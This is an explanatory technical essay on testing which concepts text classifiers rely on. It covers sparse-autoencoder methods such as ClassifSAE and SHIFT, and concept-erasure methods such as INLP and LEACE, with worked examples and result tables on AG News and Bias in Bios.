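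Ablation on the same summaries would test reliance more directly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took a step towards this when they found that negative strengths lowered the correct letter's probability. But subtracting 30 from an activation that contains 5 of the direction leaves −25, which may be as unnatural as adding 30. Ablation would remove only the 5, and the researchers could compare the resulting drop in probability with the drop from removing an equally large but irrelevant component.

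Patching from real texts would avoid invented amounts altogether. A researcher could take a circulatory summary and replace its component along the 17 chapter directions with the one from a respiratory summary:

$$h' = h + P\,(h_{\text{resp}} - h),$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that the directions span. If the model used these directions, the answer should move from H towards I, and it should move to a different letter if the options were reordered.

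Combining two real parts can still produce an unnatural activation. Grant and colleagues point out that if natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$, taking one coordinate from each of two points in it can give a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. A null result would also be weak evidence unless the patch covered a range of layers. When Shih and colleagues replaced the final token's whole activation at a single layer, the effect was close to zero in both models, but replacing it at every remaining layer made them choose the right answer every time.

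## News topics, reviews and tweets: finding concepts without a list

In the cases so far, researchers chose a concept first, such as an actor's name, sentiment or a type of disease, and then tested whether the model used it. This approach can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of. It also helps little with broad labels such as Sports or Sci/Tech, which a classifier could assign for many reasons. Le Bail and colleagues developed ClassifSAE, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, to find the concepts behind a label without starting from a list. Removing the features it finds often changes the classifier's labels, but what we can conclude about the classifier depends on how the researchers trained and removed the features.

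### Training features on the classifier's own labels

ClassifSAE needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 texts from the classification task. It uses one activation per text, from the token just before the label or from BERT's CLS token, so its features describe whole texts rather than single words. The autoencoder has twice as many features (1,536 for BERT) as the activation has dimensions, and a TopK step keeps the ten strongest features for each text.

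Training minimises a sum of three terms. The first is the usual loss for a TopK autoencoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SAE} = \frac{\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\|h - \bar h\|^2} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation in the current batch of texts. The fraction is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than using $\bar h$ for every text. The term $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ revives features that have stopped responding to any text.

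With this loss alone, the autoencoder would spend features on anything that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not it matters for the label. Le Bail and colleagues therefore train a small linear classifier $g$ at the same time. It receives only a subset of the features, $z_{class}$, and has to reproduce the label $\hat y$ that the language model gave the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{class} = -\log g_{\hat y}(z_{class}).$$

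Because the two train together, the information that $g$ uses tends to collect in the subset, while the other features account for the rest of the reconstruction. Since $\hat y$ is the model's own label, whether right or wrong, the features can also reflect the model's mistakes.

The third term penalises features that are active too often. The researchers set a target rate of 10%, which is 50 texts in a batch of 500. If $\mathcal{I}_j$ contains the 50 texts on which feature $j$ is strongest, the penalty adds up its strength on all the others:

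$$\mathcal{L}_{sparse} = \sum_j \sum_{i \notin \mathcal{I}_j} |z_i^j|.$$

A feature that is active on 80 texts thus pays for its 30 weakest activations. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{SAE} + \mathcal{L}_{class} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{sparse},$$

so reproducing the label counts for far more than reconstructing the activation.

To name a feature, the researchers had GPT-4 choose keywords from the 20 texts that activated it most. One of their classifiers was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It was fine-tuned on AG News, a collection of news articles labelled World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. GPT-J's features included "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam".

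These names are more informative than "Sci/Tech", but the activation penalty makes narrow features almost inevitable. Each topic makes up a quarter of AG News, so covering one takes at least three features that are each active on a tenth of the articles. ClassifSAE would probably divide technology news into subtopics even if the classifier's last layers treated all of it alike.

In one error that Le Bail and colleagues examined, Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on AG News, labelled a report of Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as World instead of Sports. Two of the three active features were associated with Sports. The third, associated with World, responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the mark of the news agency Agence France-Presse. The researchers think it did so because the mark often appears in World articles. If so, the classifier may have learned a shortcut much like the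 actors' names, though nobody planted this one. However, the researchers' gradient-based method estimates how much each word contributed to the feature, not to the label. Deleting "(AFP) AFP" and classifying the article again would show whether the mark caused the error.

### Two earlier discovery methods

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether a set of concepts is enough to explain a classifier's decisions. They defined the set's *completeness* as

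$$\eta = \frac{a_C - a_r}{a_f - a_r},$$

where $a_f$ is the classifier's accuracy, $a_r$ is the accuracy of guessing and $a_C$ is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts' strengths alone. If a classifier gets 93% of articles on four topics right and the concepts alone allow 86%, completeness is $0.61/0.68 \approx 0.90$. To get a label from the concepts, a small network rebuilds the activation from their strengths and the classifier's own later layers process the result. The discovery method, now usually known as ConceptSHAP, learns the concept directions and this network together. It aims for high completeness while keeping each concept close to real examples and distinct from the other concepts.

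Completeness measures a whole set of concepts, so scoring each concept takes another step. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time. Knowing whether one concept is present leaves the answer at 50-50, so either concept alone has a completeness of 0, but together they have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues score each concept with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could be added. In this example, each concept contributes 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each gets 0.5.

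A complete set is sufficient to recover the labels, but the classifier may not need the individual concepts in it. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, found that removing one of ConceptSHAP's concepts often barely changed the output. They compare such concepts to ice cream sales, which go up with sunburn because both follow hot weather. Their own method, HI-Concept, adds a term that rewards concepts whose removal changes the output:

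$$\mathcal{L}_{cau} = -\sum_i \sum_x \big|\,\psi(g(p(x)\,|\,c_i = 0)) - \psi(g(p(x)))\,\big|.$$

Here $p(x)$ contains the strength of each concept on text $x$, $g$ is the network that rebuilds the activation, and $\psi$ stands for the classifier's later layers.

Zhao and colleagues then evaluate the concepts by the same quantity on new texts, so high scores are partly a product of the training. With BERT on AG News, removing a concept changed the set's accuracy in recovering BERT's labels by an average of 2.95 percentage points without this term and 10.54 points with it. The term therefore made the same classifier appear more than three times as dependent on its concepts, although the complete set recovered 99.9% of the labels in both cases.

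The network $g$ makes this easier. Suppose a concept has strength 1 on every negative review and 2 on every positive one. To reconstruct the labels, $g$ only has to give the right activations at 1 and 2. Reconstruction doesn't constrain its output at 0, since no review has that strength, so the extra term could push that output to a strongly "positive" activation. Removing the concept sets its strength to 0, which would then flip every negative review. The flips would result from how $g$ behaves at 0 and would not show that the classifier relies on the concept.

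Zhao and colleagues also tested their concepts against human judgement. Four people saw 100 articles with BERT's labels and picked up to three words in each that they thought had caused the label. HI-Concept gave these words an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. But people pick words that would justify the label to a person, so a method that correctly traced a label to "(AFP) AFP" would do badly on this test.

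### The comparison

Le Bail and colleagues compared five methods on seven models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 Instruct (8 billion). Besides AG News, they used IMDB film reviews and two collections of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and one for sentiment. They fine-tuned five of the models. For the other two, Mistral and Llama, they kept the weights fixed and trained a *soft prompt*, a set of extra input vectors that adapts the model to the task.

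Each method had to find 20 concepts. The baselines were ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept, a plain TopK autoencoder and independent component analysis (ICA), which splits the activations into components that are as statistically independent as possible. The researchers used three main measures.

*Recovery accuracy* is the share of texts that keep their label when the concept-based reconstruction replaces the activation. The conditional label-flip rate, which counts only the texts on which the removed concept is active, is averaged over the concepts. *ConceptSim* measures how much the texts that share a concept resemble each other. A separate language model turns each text $s$ into a vector $e(s)$, and for the $N$ texts on which a concept is clearly active,

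$$\text{ConceptSim} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<i'} \cos\big(e(s_i), e(s_{i'})\big).$$

The table gives this score in standardised form, where 0 is the average similarity of two texts from the same dataset and 1 is one standard deviation above that average. Each figure is an average over the four datasets.

| Model | Method | Recovery accuracy | Conditional flip rate | ConceptSim | Texts on which a concept is active |
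|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% |
| BERT | ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 37.6% |
| BERT | HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39.2% |
| BERT | Plain SAE | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20.4% |
| BERT | ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | ICA | 99.5% | 3.1% | 0.01 | 100% |
| GPT-J | ConceptSHAP | 96.1% | 2.9% | 0.26 | 32.4% |
| GPT-J | HI-Concept | 99.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 | 59.1% |
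| GPT-J | Plain SAE | 94.5% | 9.0% | 0.15 | 35.5% |
| GPT-J | ClassifSAE | 97.1% | 12.0% | 0.47 | 9.7% |
| Llama | ICA | 93.6% | 3.7% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Llama | ConceptSHAP | 89.2% | 2.4% | 0.39 | 25.1% |
| Llama | HI-Concept | 98.3% | 7.3% | 0.10 | 61.3% |
| Llama | Plain SAE | 88.9% | 16.0% | 0.07 | 41.9% |
| ClassifSAE on Llama | ClassifSAE | 96.4% | 17.6% | 0.37 | 10.1% |

On average across datasets, HI-Concept's concepts flip about three times as many labels as ClassifSAE's on BERT and about twice as many on GPT-J, but fewer than half as many on Llama. The rates vary widely between datasets. On BERT, HI-Concept's concepts flip 53.0% of labels for news articles and 1.7% for offensive tweets.

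The ranking also depends on counting only the texts on which a concept is active. Multiplying the flip rate by the share of such texts gives a rough global effect. For Llama, this is about 4.5% for HI-Concept and 1.8% for ClassifSAE, so HI-Concept probably ranks higher there too. Its concepts are active on most texts, so each can flip more labels but is harder to interpret.

ClassifSAE's concepts were more coherent than HI-Concept's on all seven models. They were the most coherent of any method's on six, and ConceptSHAP was slightly ahead on the seventh, Llama. A score of 0.45 is still modest. If similarities were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, two texts that share a concept would be more alike than two random texts only a little over 60% of the time. On film reviews, the methods scored almost the same. The unstandardised scores for BERT were 0.310 for the plain autoencoder,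 0.305 for ClassifSAE and 0.299 for ICA.

ConceptSim also gives higher scores to concepts that are topics. A feature that detected "(AFP) AFP" perfectly would score poorly if that string appeared in articles about war, football and interest rates. A low score is therefore a poor reason to discard a feature when looking for shortcuts.

The plain autoencoder's flip rates are low partly because several of its features apparently carry much the same information, so removing one changes little. Le Bail and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on AG News by removing growing shares of the features associated with each topic. Accuracy fell steadily with ClassifSAE's features, while with the plain autoencoder's it fell less at first but had fallen by a similar amount once all of a topic's features were removed.

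### What the flipped labels are evidence of

ClassifSAE selects features that predict the label, so we would expect them to match the labels. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes the features of a similar method for images as class-separable "by construction". The flip rates are better evidence than this match, because Le Bail and colleagues measure them in the language model itself, whose later layers play no part in ClassifSAE's training. HI-Concept's flip rates don't have this advantage.

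But the direction that ClassifSAE attaches to a feature can contain more than the concept. If the only feature is one that is either on or off, the direction that best reconstructs the activations is their average when the feature is on minus their average when it is off, the same difference of averages that went wrong with the exclamation marks. Suppose a feature detects the news agency's mark "(AFP) AFP", and 90% of the articles with the mark are World news, compared with 18% of the others. Its direction then includes 0.72 of the World direction. Other features can account for some of this during training, but removing the feature also removes whatever remains, which will flip World labels even if the classifier ignores the mark.

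The layer that features come from also matters. Le Bail and colleagues took theirs from the second-to-last block of the GPT-like models and the last encoder layer of the BERT-like ones, where the label is probably almost determined. Zhao and colleagues found that concepts from BERT's late layers mostly matched one label each, while those from early layers mixed labels. A late "sports" feature may therefore represent the predicted label itself. In that case, removing it changes the label without showing whether the classifier relied on league names, match scores or something else.

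Testing a concept at a late layer can also miss a model's reliance on it. Removing a hacking feature near the output may not change the prediction if the classifier has already used the mention of hacking to choose Sci/Tech. A similar problem arises with sentiment that a model has already copied to a comma.

Earlier layers would avoid some of these problems, but they generally gave lower recovery accuracy when Le Bail and colleagues trained ClassifSAE separately at every layer of two models. In those layers, the chosen token doesn't yet hold information about the whole text.

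Finally, Le Bail and colleagues removed features from a reconstruction and not from the original activation. Comparing two reconstructions makes sense because, as Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, comparing an ablated reconstruction with the original activation would mix the feature's effect with the autoencoder's error. But Le Bail and colleagues also set every feature outside the 20 concepts to zero. Each ClassifSAE concept is active on about a tenth of the texts, so only about two are active on an average text. Removing one takes away a large part of what is left, while the real classifier receives the whole activation.

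Suppose the margin, the score for Sports minus the score for World, is the sum of three parts: 3 from a basketball concept, −1 from the other kept concepts and 2 from everything the reconstruction leaves out. The margin is 4 for the original activation and 2 for the reconstruction, so both are classified as Sports and the recovery counts as successful. Removing the basketball concept flips the label for the reconstruction, where the margin falls to −1, but not for the original activation, where it falls to 1. With other numbers, the label could flip only for the original activation. Both errors are possible because recovery accuracy measures whether the labels match, not whether the margins do.

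Removing one of the plain autoencoder's concepts flipped about 29% of Llama's tweet sentiment labels, the highest rate of any method for that model and task. But the autoencoder's reconstruction recovered only 70.5% of Llama's original labels, so many of those flips happened in a classifier whose labels already differed from Llama's.

One remedy is to subtract the feature from the original activation, as Tiwari and colleagues did with truth features. A control that removes an equally large but irrelevant part of the activation would also help. ICA's low flip rates show that not every removal changes labels, but removing its components may change the activation less.

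Even a sound flip rate does not measure the direction of the flips. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's output scores. A feature's effects rarely lay along a single direction, even when its meaning was clear. They tested fact recall and pattern completion rather than classification, but the same could happen with news. Removing "Tech-Corporations" might move some articles from Business to Sci/Tech and others the opposite way. Counting flips separately for each pair of labels would show whether a concept consistently supports one label.

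### SAE features as inputs and as clues

Researchers can also build a new classifier from an autoencoder's features, rather than use them to explain an existing one. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) took existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, added up each feature's strength over all the tokens of a text, and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression on these values to detect toxic text, harmful prompts and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.8. This was often better than a classifier based on word counts or a probe on the model's activation at the last token. The comparison with the probe is uneven, however, because the features came from every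 token and the probe's input came from only one.

It is easy to determine how much the new classifier relies on a feature. Its score is $b + \sum_i w_i f_i$, where each $f_i$ is 0 or 1, so switching off an active feature lowers the score by exactly $w_i$. But this measures how much the logistic regression relies on the feature, not how much Gemma would rely on it if asked whether a text was toxic.

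In another experiment, Gallifant and colleagues used features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict whether a 9-billion-parameter one would answer questions correctly. The predictions were nearly as good as those from the larger model's own features, and sometimes better. The larger model can't have used features from inside another model, so a feature can predict whether a model will answer correctly even if the model doesn't use it.

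*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a visual tool that also works with correlations. Kerrigan and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features on a BERT model that classifies AG News articles. Nobody can read through that many features, so the tool ranks them by the labels of the articles that activate them. For example, a user can ask for the features with the highest share of Sci/Tech articles that the model mislabeled as Business. The tool then shows the passages that activate a feature most strongly. One feature responds to match statistics and is active mostly on articles that the model correctly labels Sports.

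A high rank suggests where to look, but a feature could rank high merely because it accompanies the real cause of an error. Users can type in their own text to see whether it activates a feature, which helps them check the feature's name. To check whether the model relies on the feature, they would have to edit the text and see whether the label changes.

In a pilot study, five PhD students in related fields explored the model for 30 minutes each and generally found the rankings helpful. Some had trouble interpreting features or reproducing their behaviour with test sentences, and doubted the quality of the autoencoder. The students also found features with high error rates for which the model's confusion seemed reasonable. Without the full articles, they couldn't tell whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong.

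### Different features from the same data

A suspicious feature found in one training run may not appear in another. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Of the 16,384 features in a run, about 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Longer training reduced that 10% only to about 8%.

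Removing unstable features hurt the model's predictions less than removing stable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to account for their being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features but only 11% of the stable ones. This is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, since a mark like "(AFP) AFP" is a surface detail.

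A plausible description doesn't show that a feature is stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, but the features could still score high for interpretability.

Le Bail and colleagues used a single random seed for all their runs, so it is unclear how many of their 20 concepts would reappear with a different seed. We can't infer this from the GPT-2 figures, because those autoencoders were trained on a billion tokens of general web text without labels. The label term might make ClassifSAE's features more stable by giving them a common target, or less stable if many different sets of 20 features predict the labels equally well.

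Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs lay largely in the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space, even though their directions differed, so an unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. For example, one run might find three directions at right angles, and another might find the direction exactly between them, $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$. Its cosine similarity with each of the three is about 0.58, so it counts as a new feature, although it lies entirely in the space they span. Removing it would have a different effect from removing any one of the three, and neither result would be wrong. It makes more sense to remove the whole shared space and compare the damage with that from removing an equally large control space.

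## Gender in biographies: separating two correlated concepts

When an autoencoder finds a suspicious feature, someone still has to decide whether the classifier should use it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for repairing classifiers based on that decision. The paper tests the method on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019. Each biography is labeled with the person's profession and gender, recorded as male or female.

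### A training set without exceptions

Marks and colleagues trained their classifiers only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, which they call the *ambiguous set*. They tested the classifiers on a *balanced set* with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Each classifier is a single linear layer trained on the activations of a language model whose weights stay fixed. For Pythia-70M, a very small model, Marks and colleagues averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over all the tokens of a biography and trained a logistic regression on the average. They also trained a linear layer on Gemma-2-2B. The results therefore show what a linear layer learns to use from a model's activations, and the same model might behave differently if prompted for the profession.

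On the ambiguous set, a classifier that relies on mentions of hospitals and one that relies on the word "she" can both score 100%, and so can any mixture of the two. Testing on new biographies from the same distribution doesn't distinguish them, because those don't include male nurses or female professors either. The ambiguous set has no exceptions like the ten that gave a hint about which concept mattered in the invented example of praise and exclamation marks.

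The balanced set supplies the exceptions. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $b$ its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. The same predictions can also be scored as guesses about gender, counting "nurse" as "female". For a male nurse, the right profession is then the wrong gender, so

$$\text{profession accuracy} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{gender accuracy} = \frac{a+(1-b)}{2}.$$

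The Pythia classifier's profession accuracy was 61.9% and its gender accuracy 87.4%, which gives $a \approx 99\%$ and $b \approx 24\%$. It mislabelled about three quarters of the female professors and male nurses, so it had learned mostly gender, or something that correlates with gender in these texts. The formulas also give $a - b = 2 \times \text{gender accuracy} - 1$, so a gender accuracy of 50% means that the classifier does equally well on both kinds of biography.

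### Removing the features that a person rejects

The repair method is called SHIFT, and it has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature affects the classifier's loss on the ambiguous set, and keep the features with the largest effects. This left 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features, looking at the web texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues rejected 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46.
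3. Set the rejected features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear layer on the ambiguous set with those features still switched off.

The first step needs an approximation, because running the model again for each of many thousands of features would take too long. If feature $j$ has strength $a_j$ and $m$ is the loss, the estimated effect of setting the feature to zero is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_j = -a_j \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}\right|_{\alpha a_j}, \qquad \alpha = 0,\ 0.1,\ \dots,\ 0.9.$$

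This averages the slope of the loss at ten strengths between zero and the actual strength, which is more accurate than using a single slope when the loss is nonlinear.

Many of the Pythia features detected gendered pronouns or names. One rejected feature responded to words about women in biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. A feature that Marks and colleagues kept responded to "RN" and "nurse". Unlike in Le Bail and colleagues' experiments, the classifier receives whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, because removing a feature leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the activation.

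No step requires a labelled biography of a male nurse or a female professor. Most other methods for removing a shortcut need such exceptions.

### What changed on the balanced set

In the table, "worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
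|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Neurons chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
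| Features chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

In Pythia, removing the rejected features cut the gap between the two kinds of biography from about 75 points to 8, and retraining the classifier cut it to 4. The retrained classifier was about as accurate as one trained on the balanced set, even though its training data contained no exceptions to the correlation.

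Gemma's classifier needed the retraining much more. After the removal, its gap was only 3 points, but its accuracy on the worst group was 50%. These figures imply an accuracy of roughly 99% on the other group of exceptions, so it was probably mistaking many members of one profession for the other, whatever their gender. We would expect this if the removal had shifted all the scores while the cut-off stayed the same. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst group to 92.9%, so the information about profession was still in the activations, and the first drop doesn't show that the 43 removed features carried it.

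Retraining also tested the removal. On the ambiguous set, any remaining sign of gender is as useful as a sign of profession, so the new linear layer should have learned to use it. Gender accuracy fell slightly in Pythia and rose by less than a point in Gemma, which suggests that little usable gender signal was left.

As in the truth experiment, removing neurons is a more informative comparison than removing random features, which is a weak control. Removing 43 neurons from Gemma lowered accuracy on the worst group from 18.2% to 5.6%, even though the neurons were chosen using the balanced labels. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and Marks and colleagues found that the neurons most involved in gender were also useful for profession.

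Concept bottleneck probing was the strongest alternative. It scores each biography's similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "nurse" and "tenure", and trains a linear layer on those scores. In Gemma, it did much better than SHIFT without retraining but somewhat worse than SHIFT with retraining. It requires someone to list the relevant concepts in advance, while SHIFT starts from the features that the classifier already uses.

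### Automating the judgement and speeding up the search

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a score for autoencoders. A good autoencoder should keep gender and profession in separate features, so removing the gender features should repair the classifier. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

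$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A$ is profession accuracy on balanced data and $A_{\text{best}}$ comes from a classifier trained directly on the right concept. With the figures in the table, Pythia would score $26.6/31.1 \approx 0.86$ and Gemma $8.3/27.3 \approx 0.30$. Because the score involves no retraining, it would penalise Gemma's features for what was probably a misplaced cut-off.

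Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes the person's place as judge. For each feature, it reads the five texts that activate the feature most strongly and the five tokens the feature promotes most, then rates the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the prompt using 60 examples they had labelled by hand. Agreement with the human labels was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is moderate at best, and the judge tended to miss real connections. But scores with and without its filter correlated at 0.81, so the researchers also offer a faster version that uses no judge and removes the features contributing most to a gender probe. This is good enough for ranking autoencoders, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to remove a particular feature.

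In June 2026, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaced the search in step 1 with a regression. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts the label $y$ from the feature strengths $z$ at a single layer:

$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A\ \mathcal{L}(y, A^\top z) + \lambda\|A\|_1.$$

The second term makes most of the weights in $A$ zero or close to zero. A person then looks through the features with the largest weights and switches off those that concern gender. The table gives the search times and the accuracy after retraining.

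| Model | Method | Search time | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT | 258 s | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Pythia-70M | CircuitLasso | 37 s | 94.2% | 50.6% | 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT | 371 s | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | CircuitLasso | 47 s | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT | 908 s | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | CircuitLasso | 107 s | 96.9% | 50.5% | 91.5% |

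CircuitLasso is seven to eight times faster, and the accuracies are too close to show which method is more accurate. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the unrepaired Gemma-2-2B classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 4.1% in Yin and colleagues' experiments and 18.2% in Marks and colleagues'. The times don't include the work of the person who judges the features. At a minute per feature, judging the 59 features that CircuitLasso selected in Gemma-2-9B would take about an hour, compared with the 13 minutes saved on the search.

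The methods also explain different things. SHIFT looks for the features relied on by a classifier that takes the model's activations as input. CircuitLasso builds a new classifier from the features themselves, as Gallifant and colleagues did for toxic text, so the classifier's weights describe only that classifier.

### Why a gender probe also learns profession

Before sparse autoencoders, the usual way to remove gender was *null-space projection*, which involves training a linear probe for gender and removing the probe's direction from every activation. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, repeats these two steps.

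The method works as intended only if the probe's direction represents only gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it often won't, even under generous assumptions. They assume that profession and gender occupy separate coordinates of the activation and that the gender coordinates alone predict gender perfectly, so using profession as well can't make a probe more accurate. But common training methods also favour a wide margin between the boundary and the nearest examples, and using profession can widen that margin, so the trained probe may use it anyway.

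In an example with four biographies, the first coordinate is profession (positive for nurses, negative for professors) and the second is gender (positive for women, negative for men). The hardest cases are a female nurse at $(1, 1)$ and a male professor at $(-1, -1)$. The gender of the other two, a female professor at $(-1, 3)$ and a male nurse at $(1, -3)$, is unusually clear. A probe with weights $(0, 1)$ uses only gender and has a margin of 1. A probe with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a margin of $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$ on the hardest cases, and the other two are further away at $-0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8$. Training for a wide margin therefore selects the second probe, which also uses profession. The proof requires only that profession agree with gender in the cases nearest the boundary.

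Now use the tilted probe to "remove gender" from an activation $(1, 0)$, which has a clear sign of nursing and no sign of gender:

$$(1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48).$$

The projection has shrunk the nursing component by more than a third and added a gender component pointing towards "male". For a general activation $(p, g)$, the new profession coordinate is $0.64p - 0.48g$, so a classifier that used only profession now also depends on gender. For example, two nurses whose biographies contain little about nursing could have activations of $(0.5, 1.5)$ for the woman and $(0.5, -1.5)$ for the man. After the projection, their profession coordinates are $-0.4$ and $1.04$, so the classifier labels the woman a professor and the man a nurse.

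Some gender information also remains, since the second coordinate becomes $0.36g - 0.48p$. In Canby and colleagues' terms, the removal is neither complete nor selective. Repeating it doesn't undo the damage, because in two dimensions a second projection along a different direction leaves nothing.

Kumar and colleagues checked this on real classifiers, though not on Bias in Bios. They trained classifiers that couldn't have learned the unwanted concept, because it had the same value in all the training texts. Removing the concept should have changed nothing. In one task, the classifier had to detect contradictions between two sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the probe's data had any correlation between label and concept, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. Accuracy ended below 60% in two tasks with tweets, one of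 which used the author's gender as the concept.

Stopping INLP early can be worse. Kumar and colleagues used a synthetic task in which the classifier detected number words, the concept was sentence length, and the label and the concept agreed on 80% of texts. They examined the classifier when its accuracy first dropped, which is a common place to stop. At that point, changing the sentence length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. If the concept and the label are correlated, a fall in accuracy after INLP is therefore poor evidence that a classifier used the concept. The judge-free version of the autoencoder score also uses a gender probe to choose features, so the same tilt could affect it.

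### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, do without a probe. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at predicting a concept if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. "Beat" refers here to the usual training losses, such as cross-entropy. To hide gender from linear classifiers, it is therefore enough to make the averages for men and women equal. LEACE does this with the smallest possible change, measured by the mean squared distance:

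$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \bar h).$$

$W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ selects the direction associated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, LEACE removes only one direction.

When erasing a concept to measure how much a model relies on it, making the smallest change matters. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that also hides the concept from linear classifiers. Erasing random directions had no effect. Judged by the increase in loss, the model's reliance on parts of speech would appear more than twice as large with the older method as with LEACE.

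LEACE's guarantee is exact only on the texts used to compute the averages, and it doesn't cover nonlinear functions, which include the later layers of a language model. In the ambiguous set, all the women are nurses and all the men are professors, so making the averages for women and men equal also makes the averages for nurses and professors equal. LEACE would therefore remove every linear trace of profession, the concept the classifier is supposed to use. Unlike SHIFT, LEACE needs data that includes some male nurses or female professors.

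The data used by Belrose and colleagues included exceptions to the correlation between gender and profession, because their version of Bias in Bios covered many professions and both genders. They erased gender from BERT's classification token and measured how well a linear classifier predicted the profession. To calculate the gender gap, they took the share of women in each profession whom the classifier identified correctly and subtracted the share for men. They then took the root mean square of these differences across all professions.

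| | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
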